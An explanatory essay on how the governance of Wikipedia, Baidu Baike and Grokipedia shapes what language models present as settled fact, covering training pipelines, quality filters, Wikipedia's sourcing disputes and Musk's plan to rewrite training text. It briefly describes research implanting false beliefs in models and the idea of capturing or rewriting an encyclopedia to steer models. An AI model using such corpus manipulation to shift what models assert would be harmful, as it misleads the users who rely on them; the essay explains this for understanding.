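# How the governance of Wikipedia, Baidu Baike and other reference works shapes what language models treat as settled fact

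## How encyclopedia text reaches a language model's answers

A language model is a program that writes by predicting how a text continues, one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on language models, and people now ask them many of the questions they used to look up in an encyclopedia. Developers train these models on text that includes encyclopedias. *Datasets for Large Language Models* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of training data, lists encyclopedias as one of eight broad classes of general training text, with Wikipedia and the Chinese site Baidu Baike as the main examples. The survey attributes the frequent use of encyclopedias to ease of access.

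Volunteers write Wikipedia under rules they mostly made themselves. Grokipedia belongs to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025), which compares the two sites, explains that xAI's model Grok writes and revises Grokipedia's articles, and that readers can suggest corrections but cannot edit. The search company Baidu owns Baidu Baike and operates it under China's rules for online content. If models take their facts from these works, whoever controls an encyclopedia may partly control what a very large number of people hear stated as fact. The extent of that control is disputed, because AI developers do a lot of processing on the text before a model answers anything.

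A reference corpus is a body of text, usually an encyclopedia, that readers and AI developers treat as a store of established facts. Its governance is the set of rules and powers that determine who may write in it, which sources count and who settles disputes. Engineers use the similar phrase "reference data" more narrowly. In *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project on building training sets, it means the text used as a filter's example of high quality.

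### What makes a fact "settled" for a model

In an invented example, a 1961 demonstration at Kelmar Bridge ended in gunfire. Survivors say that soldiers fired first, and the army says that a demonstrator did. A chatbot asked who fired first could attribute the claim ("Survivors say the soldiers did"), hedge it ("Probably the soldiers") or state it outright ("The soldiers fired first"). A claim is a settled fact for a model if the model states it without attribution or hedging however the user words the question. The term describes the model's behaviour, not whether the claim is true, so a model can treat a falsehood as settled or hedge about something that no historian doubts.

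Researchers already have tools for measuring most of this. To measure hedging, *MetaFaith* (2025), a study of how models express uncertainty, uses a second model to score how assertive a statement is from 0 to 1, with special attention to words like "likely" and "probably". That second model is instructed to give 1.0 to answers that dodge the question, so anyone using the scale to test for settled facts has to remove those answers first. They also have to check attribution separately, because "The army maintains that a demonstrator certainly fired first" would presumably score high, even though the model being tested has not itself asserted who fired.

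In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewording a question changes a model's answer. They had one model write several paraphrases of each question and threw out any that shared too many words with the original. A model then judged whether both versions asked for exactly the same information, and a separate program tested whether each version implied the other. The model under test answered with random sampling switched off, so that any change in its answer came from the wording and not from chance. Under their strictest measure, a model gets credit for a question only if it answers every version correctly. Contested claims have no agreed right answer, so a tester who wants to know what a model treats as settled fact has to check whether it asserts the same thing each time.

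These checks combine into a simple score. Ask *n* versions of a question. For version *j*, let *a*ⱼ be 1 if the answer asserts the claim, *h*ⱼ be 1 if it contains no hedge, and *u*ⱼ be 1 if it credits the claim to no source or side; otherwise each is 0. Then

S = (1/*n*) × Σ *a*ⱼ*h*ⱼ*u*ⱼ

is the share of wordings to which the model gives the claim as plain fact. A claim with S = 1 is fully settled. Where to draw the line below that is a matter of choice.

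A single transcript would not establish any of this. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish an example of a behaviour from a pattern, and require enough evidence for a pattern to reject a stated hypothesis that it is absent. For Kelmar Bridge, the hypothesis might be that the model states the claim flatly in no more than half of all wordings. A tester who tries hundreds of claims will also find some that by chance look settled, and their method limits the expected share of these false finds among the patterns it reports.

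A claim can influence a model beyond its answers to direct questions. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) study claims that researchers deliberately implant in models. They test whether a model uses the implanted claim in loosely related work, whether it maintains the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activity resembles the activity that true statements produce. For the false claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, for instance, they ask the model to write code for a smart oven. "Settled fact" is narrower than their "belief depth" because it covers only the answers a user gets when asking about a claim.

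### How a model takes in text

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training goes through several stages, which are unusually easy to study in the open model Olmo 3 because the Allen Institute for AI released the data and code for each one and described them at length in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025).

Pretraining is the first and longest stage. The model works through a very large collection of text and adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, so as to predict each token from the ones before it. For a passage of *T* tokens *x*₁ … *x*_T, training pushes down the sum

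L = −Σ log p(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁).

A model's penalty in training is larger when it gave less probability to the token that came next. The formula doesn't account for whether the text is true or where it came from, so a token from an encyclopedia counts the same as a token from a forum post.

Developers change that balance by choosing what to show the model. The mixing ratio is the fraction of training text that comes from one source, and it can be tiny for an encyclopedia. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks together make up about 0.04 percent of Olmo 3's pretraining text. Upweighting a source means giving it a larger share of training than it has of the available text. An epoch is one full pass over a body of text, and developers can run several over a source they value, though Ettinger and colleagues avoided repeating any source more than roughly four to seven times.

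Mid-training follows, with a smaller and more carefully chosen mix of data. Olmo 3 used 100 billion tokens in this phase, after nearly six trillion in pretraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training. Post-training then teaches the model how to answer, refuse and behave, using sample answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and rewards for good ones. In retrieval, a system looks up documents when someone asks a question and gives them to the model to read, without changing the model's parameters.

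### The routes from an article to an answer

Encyclopedia text reaches a language model most directly when the model trains on the articles themselves. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues took the English and Simple English editions of Wikipedia as they stood in March 2023, stripped the page formatting with WikiExtractor and dropped any page of 25 words or fewer. Footnote markers and "this article is disputed" banners are part of the formatting code, so a plain-text copy can lose them while keeping the sentences they qualify. In mid-training, Olmo 3 also trained on questions and answers that a model had generated from Wikipedia passages, which were meant to improve reading comprehension. Web crawls may add more copies, since many sites reproduce or paraphrase encyclopedia articles.

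Encyclopedias also serve as examples of good text for quality filters, which are programs that score web pages to select training data. For *CCNet* (2019), researchers used Wikipedia alone, training a small language model on it in each of 48 languages. They then scored web pages by perplexity, the exponential of the average penalty per token. Low perplexity meant that a page read like Wikipedia, and the researchers sorted the pages in each language into thirds by their scores. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), describes a classifier with Wikipedia among its positive examples and raw web pages as the negative ones. When the *DataComp-LM* team tried Wikipedia as a positive example, they deleted the headings "See Also" and "References" from the articles so that the filter would score pages on their body text rather than on those headings.

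*Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) still adds Wikipedia-derived text to its positive examples to capture factual, encyclopedic prose. The filter for Olmo 3, by contrast, learned from chatbot conversations, instructions and plain-language explanations. Other filters learn to imitate a large model's ratings of how educational a page is, and are small enough to run over the whole web. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, suspect that such ratings depend partly on an encyclopedic style. To test this, they have a model rewrite web pages in Wikipedia's style without changing the information, then score both versions. Through these filters, an encyclopedia can affect what a model knows about subjects the encyclopedia doesn't cover, because it helps determine which other pages the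 model sees.

Tests of factual accuracy extend the same influence. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes 2,104 questions that a model must answer from memory, and human checkers dropped any question whose answer they could not confirm in Wikipedia. The makers chose Wikipedia because they could assume that nearly every model had trained on it. A developer who picks training data to raise scores on tests like these is, to some degree, picking data that helps a model agree with Wikipedia. The checkers also had to mark an answer as inaccurate if they found the topic in dispute, so they should have excluded the question about Kelmar Bridge. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles contested claims.

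The last route is lookup, which *The FACTS Leaderboard* tests separately with questions for which the model may search the web. The answer can then reflect the current version of an article, if the search finds the article and the model uses it.

### One sentence from edit to answer

Suppose that an open encyclopedia's article on Kelmar Bridge reads "Survivors say that soldiers fired first; the army disputes this," and an editor shortens it to "Soldiers fired first." The encyclopedia now makes the claim itself instead of attributing it to survivors. Wikipedia editors call this speaking in Wikipedia's voice, and under the site's policies they should not do it with seriously contested claims. Other volunteers can restore the old wording within minutes, or argue over it for years. If a company owned the site, it could make the change itself or forbid it. A government with legal power over the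 publisher could order the whole passage removed.

The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, regularly publishes complete copies of the site, and each copy preserves the wording at that moment. If a volunteer restores the attribution an hour after a copy is made, the short version stays in that copy for as long as developers use it. Olmo 3 came out in late 2025 with Wikipedia text from March 2023. For crawled web pages, Ettinger and colleagues kept only the most recently crawled page from each group of near-duplicates. If two versions of an article differed by a sentence, they would probably fall into the same group, and only the later one would be kept.

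Once the developer has collected the sentence, a filter may discard the page it came from. If the page is kept, the developer's mixing ratio determines how often its wording appears in training. In pretraining, the model also learns from everything else in the data about the shooting, which might include newspaper archives, memoirs and the army's website. A state that controls the press could change that other text without touching the encyclopedia. In mid-training, a rewriting program may turn the passage into the question "Who fired first at Kelmar Bridge?" and the answer "Soldiers". It could do this even with the older, attributed version if its instructions favoured short answers, and the developer would then have removed a dispute that the encyclopedia's editors had carefully recorded.

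Post-training can undo all of this or reinforce it. The developer might teach the model to give both accounts of any disputed killing, or reward it for brief, definite answers. A regulator might require the model to give the army's account or decline to answer. When a user asks, the system may also look up the live article, where the attribution was restored two years ago. The answer then depends on which pages the search returns, which the search operator controls, and on whether the model follows those pages or what it learned in training.

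*Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) examines 125 edits by the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a loose group of volunteers who add sourced material on animal welfare to articles on companies, politicians and other subjects. The paper estimates how strongly each edited passage affects a small model's predictions on related text, and it distinguishes this from measuring what a chatbot tells people. Much of the discussion of encyclopedias and AI relies on weaker evidence, inferring that a text must shape a model's answers because it is in the training data. Neither kind of evidence shows that a model treats a claim as settled fact, which would require questioning the finished model.

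### Four views of who controls the process

Supporters of open volunteer communities hold that an encyclopedia anyone may edit, under public rules about sources, is the soundest basis for what models treat as fact, and that it already plays much of that role because it is widely used in training. Advocates of private control answer that an owner who can set standards and have a machine rewrite articles is better placed to correct biases that volunteers have come to protect. Those who favour state authority hold that governments may decide what counts as established within their borders, and some governments already do so for the text models learn from. Others think the power lies with AI developers rather than encyclopedias, because developers choose, weight, filter and rewrite whatever text an encyclopedia supplies.

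Each view mixes a claim about who *should* have control with a claim about who does, and experiments on models can test only the second. The importance of that control depends largely on whether a small corpus, shown to a model several times, can determine what the model knows. If it cannot, owning an encyclopedia matters less than any of its would-be owners suppose, except perhaps through filters and tests. If it can, a serious worry is capture, meaning lasting control of all or part of an encyclopedia by a group that bends the rules towards its own view. Open editing may either invite capture or expose it. Researchers would need to measure separately whether a captured encyclopedia changes the models or other sources outweigh it.

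A chatbot that repeats a government's account may have learned it from the press, from a supervised encyclopedia or from post-training under legal pressure, and each source would need a different remedy. For those who emphasize the role of volunteer editors, it also matters whether a model learns an encyclopedia's practices or only its text. A model that learned to attribute disputed claims would have absorbed some of the encyclopedia's governance, while one that learned only the sentences would repeat the results of old editorial disputes without showing that anyone had disagreed. If a page looked up when the user asks a question reliably overrides what the model learned in training, then today's article matters more than the copy from years ago, and so does the company that decides which article the model sees.

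## The case for open volunteer rules, as on Wikipedia

Supporters of letting open volunteer communities decide what an encyclopedia presents as fact base their case on the communities' rules, not on the volunteers' expertise or impartiality. Most Wikipedia editors write under pseudonyms, and nobody checks their qualifications. Under the rules, editors judge who has published a claim and how far to trust those sources, rather than whether the claim is true, so two editors who disagree about a massacre can still look up what has been published and by whom.

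### From a published claim to a plain statement

Three policies govern the content of the English Wikipedia. Under *verifiability*, readers must be able to check a claim against a reliable published source. Editors can't add something they are certain of until such a source has published it. They must footnote direct quotations, contentious material about living or recently deceased people, and anything that another editor has challenged or is likely to challenge, citing a source that directly supports the material. Anyone may delete such material if it has no footnote. *No original research* bars editors from adding their own findings, including conclusions they draw by combining sources when no single source reaches them. *Neutral point of view* requires editors to represent, fairly and in proportion, all the significant views that reliable sources have published. Editors may not waive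 neutrality, even by agreement.

In the invented Kelmar Bridge shooting, an editor who had found a ballistics report and an old street map could not combine them to write that soldiers fired first unless a historian had already done so in print. Once historians had written about the shooting, editors would ask how common each account was among reliable sources. The beliefs of the public and the editors don't count. Wikipedians call this principle due weight. Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales offered a rule of thumb in 2003 that is still in the policy. A majority view should be easy to find in standard reference works, and a significant minority view should have prominent supporters whom an editor can name. A view that almost nobody holds does not belong in a general article, even if it is true.

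Editors must also decide whether to state a claim in Wikipedia's voice or attribute it to someone. If reliable sources conflict, editors must attribute each account to the people who give it. They should normally state a claim directly if the sources agree, and must avoid wording that makes it look disputed. In the policy's examples, an article should not call genocide evil in Wikipedia's voice, though it can report that a named person has called it evil. Nor should an article set Simon Wiesenthal's account of the Holocaust against David Irving's denial, because that would make an overwhelming consensus look evenly disputed.

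The army's denial alone would therefore not require the Kelmar Bridge article to keep attributing claims about who fired first. If nearly every serious historian came to blame the soldiers, the article could state as fact that soldiers fired first and report the denial further down as the army's position. An editor who objected would have to cite published work of comparable standing.

Wikipedia's original neutral point of view policy recommended presenting facts in wording that both supporters and opponents of an idea could accept, though it noted that some people never would. An article can now comply with the policy and still infuriate one whole side, if the published sources lean heavily enough toward the other.

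### How editors rank sources

How well due weight works depends on which sources editors weigh, and they debate this publicly on Wikipedia's *Reliable sources/Noticeboard*. When someone asked there in March 2024 whether the Indian news channel WION was unreliable, another editor asked for the usual voting options ("generally reliable", "additional considerations", "generally unreliable" and "deprecate"). The most important of these discussions are requests for comment, which editors advertise across the site and anyone may join. An uninvolved editor then closes the discussion by judging which arguments have better support in policy, so the majority's position can lose.

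Since 2018, editors have collected the results in a table known as the perennial sources list.

| Rating | What it means in practice | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | Editors may normally cite it for facts | *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal*, Al Jazeera |
| Marginally reliable | Editors decide case by case | *China Daily*, *National Review*, Salon |
| Generally unreliable | Editors should normally avoid it, and never use it about living people | The Daily Wire, Daily Kos, Discogs |
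| Deprecated | Editors generally may not cite it, except for uncontroversial facts about itself | *Daily Mail*, RT, Occupy Democrats, Grokipedia |
| Blacklisted | The site's software blocks links to it | OpIndia, Natural News, Infowars |

The *Daily Mail* became the first deprecated source in February 2017. Editors in favour cited its reputation for poor fact-checking and fabrication, while some opponents said it was reliable on certain subjects. Many ratings cover only part of an outlet's work. The technology site CNET has separate ratings for three periods, because its standards slipped after a change of owner and it later published error-ridden articles written by AI. Editors rate Fox News lower on politics and science than on other subjects.

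The most bitter of these arguments was about the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. The editor who opened the discussion (noticeboard *Archive 434*) called the ADL an odd entry among the generally reliable sources and suspected that nobody had properly tested its rating. About 120 editors took part over two months in 2024. They rated the ADL generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, roughly reliable on antisemitism where Israel and Zionism are not involved, and reliable for basic facts in its database of hate symbols. The ADL described the decision as part of a campaign to delegitimise it, and more than 40 Jewish organisations objected. The Wikimedia Foundation replied that it does not intervene in such decisions.

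The ratings change what articles cite. *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (Baigutanova et al., 2023) found that once editors had deprecated or blacklisted a source, the median citation to it survived less than a third as long as before. This result covers only the citations, and the sentence a deleted citation supported may stay in the article with a better source or with none.

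### How disputes end

An editor who reverts, or undoes, other editors' changes to one page more than three times within 24 hours risks a block. On pages about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, the limit is one revert, and only people with an account at least 30 days old and at least 500 edits may change the text. Administrators, experienced volunteers chosen by other editors, can also protect a page. Full protection allows only administrators to edit it, which moves the argument to the article's public talk page. If discussion there doesn't settle the dispute, an editor can open a request for comment.

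The Arbitration Committee, a panel elected by editors, is the highest body in this system. It rules on editors' conduct and can ban them, but it does not decide the wording of articles. In January 2025 it barred eight editors from the Israeli–Palestinian topic. News reports described six of them as pro-Palestinian and two as pro-Israeli. The committee also created a penalty that limits an editor to making at most one third of their edits in that area. The Signpost (2025), a newspaper that Wikipedia editors write about the site, reported nearly 60 kilobytes of comments in reaction by its deadline.

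Wikipedia therefore has a body that rules on editors' behaviour but none that rules on facts. An argument over wording ends when the evidence changes or one side gives up, so persistence can be a considerable advantage. The rules against canvassing, which means recruiting sympathetic people to a discussion, exist partly to limit that advantage. Both camps have broken them. Sanger lost his editing rights in June 2026 over alleged canvassing for a proposal on bias. He denies canvassing, and Bandler (2026), in *Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting ‘anti-bias initiative’*, reports that he called the site a "mob-rule anarchy".

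### The "Gaza genocide" article

An editor created this article on 29 December 2023 under the title "Allegations of genocide in the 2023 Israeli attack on Gaza". Within a week an administrator had restricted editing to experienced accounts. In mid-2024, after about two months of debate over the title, editors renamed it "Gaza genocide", and they have since rejected several proposals to delete it or rename it again. By the autumn of 2025 the first sentence defined its subject, without attributing the claim to any source or side, as the "ongoing, intentional, and systematic destruction of the Palestinian people" in Gaza, carried out by Israel. A few lines later, the introduction listed those who had recognised a genocide, including a UN commission of inquiry, human rights groups and many scholars of genocide and international law.

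An administrator locked the page completely on 28 October 2025. Wales joined the discussion only on 2 November, though some news outlets later blamed him for the lock. In a post on the talk page, he objected that the article stated in Wikipedia's voice that Israel was committing genocide, although the claim was "highly contested". He asked for immediate correction, and Gizmodo quoted him calling the page "particularly egregious". He also told CNN that it was one of the worst entries he had seen in a long time. *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?* (Wilmot, 2026) reports that his alternative would have said that governments, legal bodies and NGOs "have described or rejected the characterization of Israel's actions in Gaza as genocide". He wanted the article to separate what happened and how many people died from the legal question of what to call it.

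The replies were blunt. Wilmot quotes an editor who told Wales to "show your homework" and reminded him that he was "just an editor". A draft article for The Signpost reproduces more of the exchange, although Wales warned its writers that it might misrepresent his views. The first person to answer him thought it unfair to suggest that one of the site's most debated articles was careless work, since editors had spent dozens of hours on it and held requests for comment. Another asked why Wikipedia should give openly partisan governments and commentators the same weight as largely impartial UN and human rights scholars. Wales replied that neutrality required it, because major governments, analysts and NGOs were still debating the issue and Wikipedia's task was to document the debate.

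Outside organisations also applied pressure. In a letter, the Council on American–Islamic Relations (CAIR, 2025) and other groups called the entry well researched and Wales unfit to comment on it, citing his stated support for Israel and a $1 million award from Tel Aviv University.

Wales invoked the rule against stating seriously contested assertions as facts, and he counted governments among those contesting this one. His opponents invoked the due weight rule and counted mainly specialists. The policy's text favors his opponents in that it measures support in reliable sources, and a government at war is a poor independent source on its own conduct. It favors Wales in that editors are supposed to treat a claim as opinion when reliable sources conflict, and the article itself acknowledges dissenting academics. The policy does not specify how many dissenters make a claim seriously contested.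 In a December interview with GZERO Media (2025), Wales proposed near-unanimity "within the community". That test is stricter than the written one, and it depends on editors' own opinions, which are not supposed to matter.

Wales quoted the line that consensus cannot override neutrality, but that could not win him the argument either. Someone has to decide what neutrality requires of a particular sentence, and on Wikipedia only editors seeking consensus can do that.

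The page was still locked in mid-December 2025. Editors have used requests for comment to decide whether the first sentence needs attribution, and the unattributed version stayed. As of late 2026, the article still opens with the same definition. The introduction lists the International Association of Genocide Scholars and some governments among those who recognise a genocide. It also says that Israel and its supporters reject the term, and that some academics and countries challenge what it calls a growing consensus among specialists. The International Court of Justice has not yet given a final judgment in South Africa's case against Israel.

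Wales did not get the sentence he wanted, but readers of the whole introduction still learn that a dispute exists. If a developer's software separates the first sentence from the paragraphs that qualify it, the text a language model receives may not mention the dispute.

### What defenders claim for the system

Defenders argue that an outsider can find out how Wikipedia's editors reached a decision, and they can make this argument without believing that the editors got Gaza right. Wikipedia keeps every version of an article, with the time of each change and the account that made it. A reader who doubts the article's first sentence can check the footnotes, look up who locked the page and when, and read Wales's comments and the replies. She can also point out a flaw in the reasoning or a source that everybody missed, because no decision is final. A newspaper may correct an error, but it rarely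 publishes its staff's debate about the original story.

Defenders of open volunteer rules count Wales's defeat in the system's favour. Over the years he gave up his power to ban editors and his administrator's tools, and he now has no more say over a sentence than any other experienced volunteer. So a government that wants different wording has no proprietor to pressure, and a billionaire has nobody to buy the site from. Dash (2026) argues in *Wikipedia at 25* that this is why powerful people attack it. The editors Wilmot interviewed did not consider themselves very political and said they were loyal to policies, facts and methods. Pseudonyms protect editors, which matters because two members of Congress have opened an investigation seeking to identify some of them, according to NationofChange's *Wikipedia founders face backlash over push to rewrite ‘Gaza genocide’ entry* (2025).

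The case for open rules holds even if volunteers are biased, as long as there are volunteers on more than one side and they have to persuade each other with sources that both sides can read.

The weakness of open volunteer rules is that they let anyone check an edit without ensuring that someone does. In *Damage Done* (October 2026), the ADL complained that Wikipedia bans editors for misconduct but leaves their work in place without review. According to The Yeshiva World's *WIKIPEDIA BIAS*, the report found that 91 percent of one permanently banned editor's changes remained. The ADL has a stake in this dispute because it lost its rating on Wikipedia in 2024, and the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many edits by editors in good standing survive. Most edits are small, and a person banned for rudeness or canvassing may have cited sources accurately. Still, the complaint identifies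 a real limit, because even a reversible decision stands until a volunteer reverses it.

Volunteers may also become scarcer. Dash worries that people who ask a chatbot never see Wikipedia's pages, and so never learn that they could improve them. If he is right, AI products that depend on Wikipedia are reducing the number of people who maintain it.

### Accuracy, and what happens to contested articles

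*Internet encyclopaedias go head to head* (2005), by the journalist Jim Giles, describes the best-known test of Wikipedia's accuracy. *Nature* sent experts pairs of science articles from Wikipedia and *Encyclopaedia Britannica* without telling them which was which. In 42 usable reviews, they found about four inaccuracies per Wikipedia article and three per *Britannica* article, with four serious errors in each encyclopedia overall. *Britannica* attacked the method, and *Nature* stood by it. The comparison made open editing respectable for subjects such as chemistry, where the sources mostly agree, but it is poor evidence about the accuracy of articles on wars.

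*Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?* (Greenstein and Zhu, 2018) compares articles on the same US political topics in Wikipedia and *Britannica*, measuring slant by how much each used phrases typical of Democrats or Republicans. Wikipedia's articles leaned further towards the Democrats and were more biased overall, but they were also longer, and bias per word hardly differed. The gap in bias narrowed as a Wikipedia article went through more revisions. This supports the defenders' belief that argument improves articles, but gives little reason to trust pages that few people revise. Phrase counts also don't measure whether a statement is true.

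Who revises an article also seems to matter. In *The wisdom of polarized crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019) estimated editors' politics from the pages they had worked on, and found that teams balanced between left and right produced articles with higher grades on Wikipedia's own quality scale than one-sided teams did. Those grades measure how well an article meets Wikipedia's standards, so the result does not by itself show that balanced teams get closer to the truth.

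Wikipedia's open editing process worked, though slowly, for a pair of articles about one event in Gaza. In June 2024 Israeli forces freed hostages in Nuseirat, and many Palestinians died. Wikipedia soon had an article on the rescue that followed the official Israeli account, and another on the massacre that used figures from the Gaza Health Ministry. Wikipedia's policy forbids such forks, where each side keeps its own page. After edit wars and restrictions on both pages, editors merged them in January 2025 as "Nuseirat rescue and massacre". Readers now get both accounts in one place, but for some seven months the account they saw depended on which article they opened. A copy of Wikipedia made in that period would contain both articles.

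Disputes over other articles remain unresolved. In 2020 the journalist Omer Benjakob described editors on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict as two camps in a stalemate, and in 2025 Stephen Harrison, who covers Wikipedia for Slate, wrote that many Wikipedians deliberately avoid its most heated pages. The Arbitration Committee has found that banned people keep returning under false accounts. The 500-edit threshold keeps out many of them, but also newcomers who know the subject. Only a fairly small group can therefore edit in these areas, and mixed teams become harder to assemble.

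Articles can also become stable because the people who dispute them leave. Early Wikipedia treated pseudoscience and conspiracy theories with a good deal of deference, and it now labels them as such, though its neutrality rule barely changed. In *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss* (2023), Sverrir Steinsson attributes the shift to a series of early disputes in which opponents of fringe ideas won the argument over what the rule meant, after which many of the losers quit. This is an improvement for readers who want accurate articles on subjects such as homeopathy, but the same process could drive out people with a defensible minority view, and the resulting lack of dispute would look much like agreement.

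### Whether the rankings import a slant

Critics on the American right argue that if editors trust the mainstream press and universities, and those institutions lean left, then even an editor who follows every rule will produce an article that leans left. The Media Research Center, a conservative group, calls Wikipedia's perennial sources list a blacklist, and *The Times* of London suspected in a 2017 editorial that editors had punished the *Daily Mail* for its opinions. This objection drives the political campaigns against Wikipedia more than any single article does.

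Editors reply that they rate outlets on fact-checking, not politics. Left-wing outlets with low ratings include Daily Kos, Occupy Democrats, The Grayzone and MintPress News. Policy explicitly allows biased sources, so an editor may cite a partisan magazine that gets its facts right. Corrections and retractions are public, so a defender of a low-rated outlet can bring evidence and ask for a new discussion. Outlets with good ratings can also lose them. In August 2026 The Wikipedia Flood (2026), a blog hostile to the site, described an open request for comment on CBS News, which until then had a good rating.

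That discussion also gives the critics some support. It arose partly because a new CBS anchor had said that the press put too much weight on academics and elites. A veteran administrator worried that the network might disregard experts, but said editors should wait for its actual reporting before acting. In the blog's view, CBS was being marked down for questioning the institutions that editors trust. The administrator's caution suggests a fairer reading, but his worry shows that editors consider deference to experts part of reliability.

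The reply therefore works better against a charge of favouritism than against the original objection. The low ratings of some left-wing outlets show that editors are not simply punishing conservatives, but not that the highly rated newspapers and journals are balanced as a group, and the due-weight policy would reproduce any slant they share. Wikipedians accept this as a consequence of the system. Under Wikipedia's policy, anyone who can prove an unpopular theory must publish the proof elsewhere first, so when the best sources share an error, Wikipedia will repeat it until they change. The alternative is to let someone overrule the sources on personal authority, and people would then argue about who that person should be.

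### Different rules in different languages

Each language edition governs itself. The German edition, for instance, holds back changes by new users until an experienced editor reviews them, whereas changes to most English pages appear at once. Wikimedia's explanatory page *Neutral point of view* notes that the policy exists in every language of the projects that have adopted it, but that the details vary significantly. *Templates and sovereignty* (2026) describes editors as embedding their own sovereign authority in the site's multilingual policies.

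Source ratings do not carry over between language editions either. The Persian edition relies heavily on Iranian state media, and English editors have deprecated several such outlets. In 2022 an EU team that tracks disinformation reported that the Russian, Arabic, Spanish, Portuguese and Vietnamese editions were citing pro-Russian sites on the English blacklist. Small editions have fewer people to notice unreliable sources, and in a few of them one faction has taken control.

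The editions can therefore contradict each other on points that each states as fact. In late 2017 the English and Hebrew articles called Jerusalem the capital of Israel, while the Arabic article placed it in occupied Palestine and reported that Israel claimed it as its capital. In 2021 Hebrew editors replaced "occupation" with "rule" in the title of their article on the Israeli occupation of the West Bank. Olmo 3's Wikipedia text came from the English and Simple English editions, so that text would have contained only the English-language editors' wording. A developer who adds the Hebrew and Arabic editions trains the model on contradictory statements of fact, with no note that editors of other editions decided differently.

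## The case for a privately controlled encyclopedia, as with Grokipedia

Hebrew and Arabic readers get different accounts of Jerusalem because separate communities write for them. Larry Sanger, who started Wikipedia with Wales in 2001 and ran it day to day for its first 14 months, wants that kind of variety within a single language. In *Nine Theses* (September 2025), he proposes that Wikipedia host competing articles on the same subject. The editors of each article would declare their framework and try to be neutral within it. Wikipedia could then have both a conservative and a socialist article on Kelmar Bridge.

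### Sanger's case against consensus

According to Sanger, "consensus" in Wikipedia's first year meant that editors who disagreed about the facts could still agree on a text that set out each side's view and attributed it. He argues that even this agreement became impossible as the number of editors grew, and that senior editors and administrators now pick one view, or a few, and call the result consensus. He says the winning view is usually that of a Western ruling class, which he describes as globalist, academic, secular and progressive.

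He says that the perennial sources list makes this worse by shutting out the outlets that might supply other views. He would abolish it, let editors cite the outlets it excludes, and have articles explain how different groups rate them. He would also rewrite the neutrality policy to bar articles from taking sides on divisive political or religious questions, even if one side dominates universities and the mainstream press.

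Under that rule, Wales would have got the sentence he wanted on Gaza. But someone would have to decide which questions are divisive enough to qualify. Many people reject evolution on religious grounds, and an article that took no side on it would be worse than the one Wikipedia has.

Most of Sanger's other theses are about power. He counted the users with the most authority on Wikipedia, including members of the Arbitration Committee, and found that only 14.5 percent give a full real name. He wants all of them to do so, and wants the Wikimedia Foundation to pay to protect them. He also wants indefinite blocks to be rare and to require the agreement of at least three administrators. Under his proposals, the public would rate articles, and an elected assembly would make editorial policy, with one vote per person. He adds that "government may have to act" if Wikipedia's leaders keep avoiding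 accountability.

Sanger wants Wikipedia to have named officials, elections, and several articles on a topic where it now has one, none of which requires a private owner. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, also worries about how Wikipedia's editors manage themselves, but he objects that Sanger would manage them from the top down. He also quotes a report that Sanger's theses set off new Republican calls for reform.

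### The letters from Congress

Republicans in Congress had already begun to press the Foundation. On 27 August 2025 James Comer and Nancy Mace, of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to ask for records of organised attempts to manipulate articles, including attempts by foreign governments and by people at universities that receive US public money. They also asked for IP addresses and other identifying details of accounts that the Arbitration Committee had disciplined. Their investigation alarms defenders of pseudonymous editing. On 3 October Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote about left-wing bias and objected to the perennial sources list.

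Comer and Mace mostly asked whether people had broken Wikipedia's rules, while Cruz, like Sanger, objected to the rules themselves. Both letters went to the Foundation, which neither writes the articles nor rates the sources. Defenders of Wikipedia see that separation as a protection, but a critic could reply that it leaves nobody accountable when a sentence is wrong or unfair.

### Musk's plan

Elon Musk's complaint is close to Cruz's. He calls Wikipedia "Wokepedia", and *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) quotes him describing it as an "extension of legacy media propaganda".

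Musk's remedy began as a plan for training data. On 21 June 2025 he wrote on X that xAI would use its next Grok model to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and then retrain on the result. He complained that models trained on uncorrected text take in far too much garbage. The same day he asked X users to send in "divisive facts" for training Grok, by which he meant politically incorrect but true ones.

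Pretraining does not take into account whether a text is true. A developer who wants a model to have different beliefs therefore has to change the text or how often it appears in training, and Musk proposed changing the text.

At the All-In Summit, a technology conference, Musk described how Grok rewrites Wikipedia's pages (Fortune, 2025). In a podcast interview that PolitiFact quotes, Grok's instruction is to research the rest of the internet, fix the mistakes in Wikipedia's articles and "add a lot more context". Sanger writes in The Blaze that his interview with Tucker Carlson about the theses prompted Musk to announce Grokipedia the next day.

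An owner can address some of the critics' complaints quickly. xAI could change how Grokipedia treats a newspaper in every article at once, while Wikipedia's editors would argue for weeks and then correct pages by hand. Readers also know that xAI is responsible for what Grokipedia publishes. A second encyclopedia, even a slanted one, gives people something to check the first against. Sanger wanted competing articles partly for this reason, although Grokipedia offers only one article on each subject, in one voice.

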